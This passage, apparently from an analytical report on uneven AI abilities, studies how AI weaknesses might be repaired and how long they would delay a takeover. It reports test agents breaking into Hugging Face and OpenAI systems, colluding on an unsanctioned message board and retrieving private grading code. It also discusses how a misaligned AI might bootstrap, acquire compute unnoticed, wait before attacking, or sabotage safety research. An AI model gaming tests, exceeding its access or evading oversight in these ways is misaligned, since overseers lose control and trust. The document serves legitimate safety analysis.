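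The Korean experiment shows that two models can fail the same test but differ greatly in how easy they are to fix. An absent skill and a hidden one can both produce a bad score, but a little extra training can help tell them apart. If a natural weakness disappears after training on a few examples, the model probably had most of the skill already.

### Skills that an AI has but withholds

A company can also stop users from using a skill without removing it, usually by training the model to refuse certain requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes evidence that this training often puts a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Another way is to put safeguards in the software around the model.

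Anthropic sells one model in two forms, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as "the same underlying model". Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A user who tested only Fable might conclude that the model was bad at some kinds of biology, when it was actually not allowed to help.

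Anthropic's June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that at launch, an older and less capable model answered when a user asked Fable about certain topics. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but it sometimes affected harmless requests. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce such mistakes, while still barring work in areas like virology and toxicology. Users regained much of the withheld biology help as soon as Anthropic changed the safeguards.

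In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair of models judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Safeguards help prevent this misuse as long as the company controls the model and users can't get around them, but they don't reduce the model's underlying ability. If someone stole the model, or it escaped and ran on other computers, the safeguards in Anthropic's software would not go with it.

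### Natural weaknesses may be harder to fix

These experiments support the claim that a weakness can be easy to remove, but they tested it only under favourable conditions. The researchers knew exactly what was missing and already had the text or exercises that would restore it. They also knew that the model could learn the skill, because an otherwise similar model had learned it. A developer trying to fix an AI's poor political judgement may have none of these advantages.

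Natural weaknesses in the best models have also persisted despite extensive training and commercial pressure, so they are probably harder to fix than a gap a researcher has just created. The amount of retraining in these studies is therefore a poor guide to how long natural weaknesses will last.

These experiments are a better guide to what happens when developers deliberately leave knowledge out of a model. Filtering the training data seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities. This partly answers the objection about competitors, since a company could leave out a little dangerous biology without making its model worse at programming. Filtering could also make a freely downloadable model harder to misuse. But a rival could leave the dangerous knowledge in, and a capable AI might learn it from the right documents without anyone retraining it.

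## Whether an AI could repair its own weaknesses

Even if developers leave a skill out of an AI, the AI might add it later. An AI that is good at AI research could retrain itself or build a new model with the missing skill. Researchers call this bootstrapping, which means using one strong skill, especially AI research, to gain others.

Bostrom gave the best-known version of the idea in *Superintelligence*. He lists several superpowers and singles out intelligence amplification because an AI that has it can develop the others. An AI that was very good at designing neural networks but very bad at persuasion or strategy could design a system that was good at both. On this view, an AI's initial skills matter much less than the skills it can acquire.

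An AI that is bad at AI research might still bootstrap by using its other strengths. A very persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, one that was good at business could pay for the work, and one that was good at hacking could steal the results. But its weakness at research would make it depend on people who may question what it is doing. Yudkowsky's argument that powerful AIs will have few weaknesses also relies on bootstrapping to remove any that the developers leave.

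### The steps of a repair

To fix a weakness, an AI would have to notice it, find a training signal (some way to score its attempts), get computing power, train, and check the result. Some weaknesses don't interfere with any of these steps. For example, an AI that is bad at Korean can easily find that out, and there is plenty of Korean text to train on. Repair is harder when one of the steps requires the missing skill.

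An AI that judges itself badly may not notice its own weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, mistook its own misplaced clicks for software bugs, so it would presumably have tried to repair the browser rather than itself. But an AI could also find its weaknesses by reading other people's tests of it or studying which of its projects failed. Training a larger model or using more varied data might even remove a weakness that nobody had identified.

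Finding a training signal is usually harder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which covers the company's use of Claude models in its own research up to mid-2026, shows how quickly AI can improve when the signal is good. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This task can be scored precisely by timing the code, but there is no comparable way to score a plan for winning political power.

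The AI could train itself by rewarding whatever looks good to it. But a bad strategist would reward bad strategies, and training would make it better at producing plans that appeal to a bad strategist. This problem may be avoidable, since judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, and a Go program can learn from who wins without anyone judging its moves. An AI could similarly practise politics in a simulation, but it would need to understand politics fairly well to build a realistic one.

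A poor judge can sometimes train a better student. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. The company measured success as

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The strong model therefore ended up far better than its weak supervisor, and almost as good as if it had trained on correct answers. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which a bad strategist would struggle to do. The result also didn't transfer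 cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic uses in its products.

A lack of computing power is less likely to stop an AI that works inside an AI company, especially if its job is to improve models. An AI acting alone would have to buy computing power, steal it or persuade someone to provide it, and if it was bad at one of these, it could still try the other two. An AI that was bad at avoiding attention would be more limited. It might get away with a small amount of extra training, but training a leading model from scratch takes a huge number of chips, which people would probably notice.

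The training itself is mostly engineering, so an AI could do it without any talent for persuasion or politics. Current AIs are very good at engineering. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little written information, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days.

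Checking whether the training worked raises the same problem as finding a training signal. An AI that can't tell good persuasion from bad can only check by trying to persuade real people, who might report it. A repair can also seem complete when it isn't, as happened each time KataGo's developer trained it against the ring attack. An AI attempting a coup might discover such a failure too late.

### When people do the step the AI is bad at

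An AI that can't do one of these steps may be able to leave it to people. Their part then limits how fast the whole process can go. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that the AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it does that share. The table shows the result when s is 100, and the limit if the AI could do its share instantly.

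| Share sped up (f) | Speed-up with s = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 |

If the AI does 90% of the work (f = 0.90), making it infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only from about 9 to 10. If it instead learned to do nine-tenths of what people still did, f would rise to 0.99 and the speed-up to about 50. A company whose AI is already very fast therefore gains much more by fixing the AI's weaknesses than by making it even faster at what it already does well.

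The law also explains why human help keeps people involved. With f = 0.90 and s = 100, people do only a tenth of the original work, but their part takes up about 92 percent of the time the job now takes. The job can't be finished without them, so they have many chances to object. However, they might have noticed something wrong in the nine-tenths they no longer do.

A misaligned AI that tries to repair itself in secret has no such help. If it can't do the last tenth of the work, it never finishes the repair, so it doesn't get a ninefold speed-up.

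Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, but companies can reorganize it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic considers itself a textbook example of the law, because human review became the slowest step as Claude wrote more code. The company now has Claude review proposed changes too, and found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect the same pressure across the economy, because whatever still requires people becomes a bottleneck that businesses want to automate.

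Companies can also make the weak step less important. According to Anthropic, people are still better at "research taste", which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. But it argues that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas, and that researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute most efficiency gains in AI algorithms to many small changes. If so, an AI with mediocre taste could more easily rely on search, as chess programs do.

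Every experiment uses computing power, and good research taste saves a lot of it by ruling out bad experiments. Morris and colleagues suggest that AI could also make computing power less of a limit. A model that was exceptionally good at scheduling experiments and making code efficient could get much more research out of the same hardware, even if it had few original ideas.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

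Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. An October securities filing put the share at over 90 percent for September. The typical engineer at Anthropic added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times.

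These figures count lines of code, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that if engineers' other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise their output of code only so far. If coding used to take half their time, output could at most double. An eightfold increase suggests that the other work has sped up too, or that engineers now produce code they wouldn't have bothered with before. The second explanation accounts for at least some of the increase. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error by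 a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so without Claude it probably would never have been done.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind this estimate. If they share a blind spot with the models that did the work, the estimate may be too high.

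Claude's research judgement also seems to be improving. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for the newer Mythos Preview. This suggests that newer models have better judgement than older ones. It doesn't show that the models have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

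Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the most thorough outside assessment, which METR carried out. Over eleven weeks, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

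METR's main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, calculated for Anthropic's models. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

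Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that analysis to judge whether some weakness will soon hold back progress.

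A doubling may sound modest, but it probably requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If each had contributed half of the progress, and only the methods sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

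½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour L and the computing power for experiments C are about equally important, so that

pace of better methods ∝ √L × √C

Tripling the pace with the same C requires nine times as much L. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to perhaps 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls this estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

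Under Amdahl's law, AI can make researchers ten times faster only if it speeds up more than nine-tenths of their work. Yet METR found that AI could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". If both findings are right, AI's weaknesses have kept people involved in the research but have not stopped it from speeding up a lot.

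However, METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, which are the ones with good training signals. The measurement is much weaker evidence about how quickly AI could help remove a weakness in strategy.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for accelerated progress, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

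### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to learn lasting new skills from experience after training has ended. A system with this ability could fill many of its gaps just by working, so it could mostly skip getting computing power and running a separate training project for each one. If all copies of the system could share what they learned, thousands of them doing different jobs might improve faster than any person.

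Long-term memory storage looked like one of AI's clearest weaknesses in 2025, because GPT-5 scored zero on it in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. By late 2026, AI agents could get around much of the problem by keeping records, which is why GPT-6 Astra did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software around it preserved more of its earlier reasoning.

Written records are a good substitute for remembering facts, but a less reliable way to acquire skills. A person can't learn to swim by taking notes, and an AI that writes down "be more tactful" may still not know how. It is unclear whether any leading model can acquire a lasting skill from its work the way a new employee does.

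AI systems also learn from one version to the next. Genewein and colleagues think models are plausibly already producing better training data for their successors. If a company turns a model's mistakes in March into exercises for the model it releases in June, the product has learned from experience even though neither model did. This is slower than learning on the job, and people can still test each new version before they release it. A system that learned continually could lose a weakness at any time, so its pre-release test results would gradually become outdated.

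Continual learning still requires feedback, so it would help least with skills that are hard to score, such as long-term strategy.

### Whether a flawed AI could trust its successor

If a misaligned AI builds a new model that has the skills it lacks, it faces the same problem its own developers faced, because the new model may not share its aims. If the new model is also much more capable, the old one probably can't control it.

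This could make an AI reluctant to bootstrap. An AI that knows it is bad at alignment might make only small changes, such as training itself in one extra skill, or wait until it understands the problem better. In both cases its weaknesses last longer. But this protection works only if the AI realises how bad it is at alignment, and overconfidence was common among the models that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026. An overconfident AI might create a successor that lacks the weakness that limited the original and shares neither its aims nor ours.

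The AI doesn't have to be disloyal for this to happen. A company might ask a well-meaning model with poor judgement to help train the next one, and the helper might reward the wrong behaviour without noticing. As The Decoder, a technology news site, reports, Anthropic warns that if AI comes to build its own successors without people, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood". Small errors add up quickly. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of preserving the intended aims, to take an invented figure, the chance that ten generations would all do so is

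0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

People or other AIs might catch and correct an error, so the true chance could be higher. It could also be lower, since a model with slightly wrong aims may be worse at passing on the right ones.

Morris and colleagues expect AI to remain uneven, but they also report the opposite view, that a sufficiently advanced AGI would by definition be able to teach itself whatever it lacked. Even if that is true by definition, the first AGI may not be that advanced. It could be excellent at AI research and still depend on people to tell it whether its political judgement had improved. Genewein and colleagues add that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. It might learn very quickly from evidence, but some evidence comes only from slow experiments or from watching how people react.

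## How much time a weakness would buy

A weakness can protect people for a while even if developers or the AI will eventually remove it. The delay is most valuable if flawed AIs reveal the danger before a more capable one can cause harm, and if people use the time well.

### Flawed attempts may come first

AIs will probably be able to attempt to take over the world well before any of them could succeed. A misaligned AI can make an attempt if it escapes its developers' control and believes it has a chance, but to succeed it must also defeat everyone who then tries to stop it, which probably takes far more ability in many more fields.

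Developers will build many intermediate systems with different flaws. If some of these are misaligned, some will probably attack too early and fail. People could study the failures, improve their defences and perhaps use other AIs of the same period against later attackers. The argument doesn't depend on when AI reaches "human level", since an exact digital copy of the chess champion Bobby Fischer's mind would arguably be an AGI but could hardly conquer the world.

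AI might close even a large gap in ability quickly, as it did in Go. A takeover is much harder to practise than Go, but AI could still improve quickly at the other skills a takeover needs.

A bigger problem is that an AI able to attempt a takeover may also be sensible enough to wait. Even people with no conscience mostly avoid crimes when they expect to be caught. A patient AI could behave well for years and put off every step it might get wrong. People would then have no failed takeovers to study, and would discover the misalignment only once the AI could win.

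Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developers may replace it or discover its plans, and a rival AI with different aims may act first. A flawed AI has the most reason to hurry, because a better model will soon make it obsolete.

A simple model shows how one overconfident AI could spoil things for the patient ones. The numbers are invented. Suppose that several misaligned AIs start preparing at the same time, and that each really needs 10 years. Each makes its own estimate of the time it needs and attacks when that time is up. The estimates are right on average, but they have a standard deviation of 2 years. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, so

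expected time of first attack = 10 − 2k

where k is how many standard deviations below the average the lowest of the estimates typically falls.

| Number of AIs | k | Expected first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.3 years |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 years |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.5 years |

In the model, the first of a thousand AIs to attack does so after about a third of the preparation it needs. This result depends on the AIs' estimates being independent, but Kaddour and colleagues found that AIs from three rival companies usually made the same forecast about whether they would succeed at a task. A thousand copies of three AIs may therefore provide closer to three independent estimates than a thousand. If the AIs also share a tendency to be too cautious, perhaps none will attack early. But tests have mostly found overconfidence, which would make the first attack come earlier, regardless of the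 number of AIs.

The number of warnings also depends on how common misaligned AIs are. If nearly all advanced AIs were misaligned, people should see many clumsy attacks. If very few were, there might be no warning, but there would be plenty of trustworthy AIs to help with defence.

McCluskey (2023), in *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World?*, considers what an AI's first serious attempt at conquest would look like. He assumes that AI keeps improving at no more than five times its recent pace, that several different AIs are near the frontier, and that they are about as willing to take risks as people are. He compares the AI that moves first to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual resources. That AI might be better than the US government at influencing public opinion, where it can learn from feedback, but worse at fighting a war, where it can't easily test its ideas.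 He expects AIs to judge their own abilities well on predictions that are easy to check, but sees no reason why an early AGI would be good at predicting new kinds of conflict with people.

McCluskey gave something like this more than a 10 percent chance, on his assumptions. He doesn't find it reassuring, because the AI could do enormous damage before it failed. People might shut it down in time and treat the attempt as a warning. But the AI might also set progress back by a century, kill almost everyone, or leave the Earth lifeless and then stop working because it couldn't maintain its power supply and chips without people.

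### An estimate from time horizons

METR's measurements give a rough way to estimate how long a weakness might last. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

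Suppose an AI has everything it needs for a takeover except the ability to complete a project that would take one person 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. The number of doublings it needs is

log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2

At 3.6 months per doubling, the ability would take about 22 months and arrive around September 2028. METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled more slowly from 2019 to 2025, about every seven months. At that pace, the ability would take about 43 months and arrive in mid-2030.

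The 2,000-hour figure is an assumption. Nobody knows how long a project an AI would have to be able to complete in order to take over, or whether length is the right way to measure the difficulty. But even if the true figure were 20,000 hours, the ability would arrive only about 12 months later at the faster pace, or 23 months later at the slower one.

Some plans may not need a long time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. Similarly, a thousand copies of an AI that is bad at long projects could carry out a plan made up of independent break-ins.

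A 50 percent success rate can hide tasks that a model can't do at all. METR says that GPT-5, with a time horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. Trying again won't help with the tasks it always fails. An AI that gets only one chance at a takeover would need much better odds than 50 percent. METR doesn't report time horizons at 99 percent reliability because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. It expects these time horizons to grow at a similar pace, since the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar. If so, requiring more reliability would delay an ability by a fixed number of months.

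The starting figure is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's earlier method and finds that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a consistent error in the estimates of how long people take could make the time horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

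Real work may be much harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and need little background knowledge. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' own data with extrapolations of METR's chart. For September 1, Naam's reconstruction of the METR trend gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

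The table shows how long it would take to reach 2,000 hours from each of these starting points. I use 3 hours for OpenAI's research tasks at roughly 50 percent success.

| Starting time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 62 hours (METR's figure is 2.3 times too low) | 18 months | 35 months |
| 27 hours (METR's figure) | 22 months | 43 months |
| 12 hours (METR's figure is 2.3 times too high) | 27 months | 52 months |
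| 3 hours (OpenAI's research, about 50% success) | 34 months | 66 months |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's research, 80% success) | 48 months | 93 months |

Even the most pessimistic view of current AI in this table gives only about four years at the faster pace, or eight at the slower one. Naam's data suggest that the slower pace may be more accurate for real work, at least at OpenAI. But Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and its models may be ahead.

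Progress could also speed up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, the 22 months would shrink to about 17.

### Why a weakness might not follow the trend

The estimate covers the time until the AI gains the missing ability, but the weakness may delay the AI's plan by less than that, because the AI may also lack other skills it needs. If it took 18 months to acquire those, the weakness would add only the last 4 of the 22 months.

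A better measure of the time gained is the lag between the AI's strong skills and its weak one. If time horizons at both double at the same pace, then

lag = doubling time × log₂(strong time horizon / weak time horizon)

A hundredfold gap would give people about 24 months at the faster pace and 47 at the slower one. METR expects AI's time horizons on economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so gaps of this size are plausible. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer, but at very different levels, which gives the formula some support.

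Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 software tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has comparable data on projects lasting 2,000 hours, where the relationship could change again.

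Some weaknesses don't have a useful trend to extrapolate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests of judgement. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a model's success rate is zero, nobody can calculate how quickly it is doubling. The skill might appear suddenly after a change in training, or it might take many years.

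Closely related skills can also differ a lot. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, including the two best models on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None met Epoch's standard for employees. A general measure of progress can therefore be a poor guide to when a particular weakness will disappear.

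### What people could do with the time

An AI that was very good at safety research but too weak to take over could help people prepare for its successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives this as one reason to automate AI research, since an automated researcher could also study safety and alignment. OpenAI says it has built a research "intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. On the 22-month estimate, that would leave about six months before AI could complete 2,000-hour projects.

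Even a misaligned AI might do useful safety work, because good work would help it seem trustworthy. People could use the results they were able to check, but they would have to be much more careful with the rest, because the AI might sabotage the research that would expose it.

However, the same weakness may make an AI bad at both takeover and safety research. Designing good evaluations is an important part of safety work, and METR's test suggests that current models are bad at it. An AI with poor judgement might plan a takeover badly, but it would also struggle to decide which safety problems matter or whether a solution would still work on a much more capable system. Such an AI would probably be most useful for safety problems that people can define and score, like the weak-supervision problem that Anthropic gave its team of Claude agents.

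Toner argues that people should start developing protective uses of AI now, such as safety research, biodefence and cyberdefence, because uneven progress could leave AI lagging in these skills. If AI improved evenly, people could wait for better models. She also thinks a long period in which people and AIs need each other would be good for AI control, which means using other AIs and restrictions to contain a system that may be misaligned.

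This advice is sensible, but it's hard to improve only the protective side of a skill. An AI that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker use them. Research on how AIs deceive people may help developers detect deception, but it could also teach a later model to hide its deception better. An AI that speeds up safety research will usually speed up other AI research too, which leaves less time to prepare.

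Developers can still give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog cites an estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that the best freely downloadable models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Software companies can fix a lot of flaws in that time, but hospitals and water companies that rarely update their computers may need longer.

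Lawmakers are slower still. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and took more than three years to come into force, in August 2024, and many of its rules applied later. A law started from scratch today might easily miss a deadline 22 months away, but could meet one 43 months away. Governments that had already drafted emergency powers could act sooner. A law that slowed AI development would also extend the deadline, since the estimate assumes companies keep improving their models.

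### The case for slow change

Some researchers think people will have decades to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly. It distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and people and organisations deciding to adopt those products. Each step has its own speed limits, so better models don't immediately change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

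"AI as Normal Technology" rejects scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable. If this is right, how soon AI overcomes a weakness might not matter much, because society would have time to adapt anyway. The paper recommends resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. It argues that drastic measures to stop superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

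AI has improved very quickly since they wrote this in April 2025. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The faster progress makes a sudden jump in ability more plausible than it seemed in 2025.

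But it doesn't refute the claim that adoption is slow. A hospital won't reorganise just because a model has scored well on a programming test. The companies Mollick describes, with 10,000 private AI accounts, and Hong's disappointing results at Epoch fit the claim quite well.

But adoption has been fast in AI research, the industry that matters most for removing AI's weaknesses. OpenAI reports that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. According to Udinmwen, some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents in a day. An escaped AI or a criminal also doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt AI before attacking them. Slow adoption limits how much power people hand over to AI, so it offers much more protection against gradual disempowerment than against an attack.

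Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on resilience holds up better than their forecast. Better backups, faster repairs and stronger defences against disease would help whether AI takes two years or thirty to become dangerous. Toner reaches a similar conclusion despite a very different view of how fast things may change.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable incident that could lead people to act against a larger danger. The hopeful argument about flawed attempts depends on warning shots happening and people responding to them. A possible example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

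METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's preliminary account was that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. METR concluded that most of the agents seemed to want to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

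The agents got into OpenAI's own computers as well as another company's. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the others' work on July 19 to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed settings for the evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

Redwood has argued that the kind of misalignment behind the break-in could carry over to AIs that automate AI research, with much worse results. The commenter on Redwood's blog accepts this as a coherent account of how a takeover could begin, but points out that the incident doesn't establish it. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual safeguards for the test, and the task was about hacking. The agents' interest in scores is also an inference from what they did and wrote, and no public evidence shows that they had a lasting desire for power.

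The break-in therefore supports only part of the argument that flawed attempts will come first. It shows that AIs can do serious, unauthorised things well before they could take over, and that they won't always wait. But these agents were not trying to take over, and they succeeded at much of what they were trying to do. A patient AI that was hiding its aims would have produced no incident, so the break-in is not evidence either way about whether such AIs exist. Hundreds of these agents also worked together, which suggests that a thousand copies may not behave like a thousand independent rivals.

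The attack prompted a limited response. OpenAI disclosed what had happened, and METR investigated. Anthropic then disclosed four break-ins by its own models during tests. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

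None of this stopped OpenAI from releasing more capable models. GPT-6 Astra came out in September and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November, and both beat the UK institute's hardest hacking test. Disasters have sometimes had much larger effects. The Chernobyl accident helped slow the growth of nuclear power for decades, and the September 11 attacks changed airport security around the world. But those events killed people in ways everyone could understand, whereas a break-in during a software test is easy to dismiss as a technical problem. If people respond only to warnings that frightening, they may not use all the time a weakness gives them.

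The public also learned about this incident under favourable conditions. The Redwood commenter notes that OpenAI had monitoring, could change its controls, and chose to publish its findings, and that Hugging Face had its own security team. A hostile government running a similar model on its own computers might not tell anyone.

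## When the weakness is itself the danger

A weakness can also cause harm. An AI that is bad at planning or persuasion may be less able to hurt people, but one that is very effective but has poor judgment may hurt them without meaning to. Such an AI would be safer if it had better judgment or were less capable.

### The Golem Problem

Morris and colleagues call it the "Golem Problem" when a system is superhuman in a narrow field, such as programming, but lacks the common sense to use its skill safely. If someone gives such a system a narrow goal, it may achieve the goal without foreseeing what else its actions will do. The name comes from Jewish folklore, in which a golem is a clay figure that comes to life and obeys orders, often too literally.

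Most weaknesses don't make an AI more dangerous, just as being unable to write poetry doesn't make a skilled hacking AI more dangerous. The weakness has to be in something that normally restrains the strong skill, such as foreseeing consequences, asking permission or knowing when to stop. Morris and colleagues also contrast two models. One is very persuasive but often wrong about facts, so it could mislead people even if nobody intended harm. The other is good at cyberattacks but easy to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safeguards, so it would be very useful to a criminal.

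### Four break-ins during tests

The four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 come close to being examples of the Golem Problem. Each happened during a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions also didn't specify which computers were off limits, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

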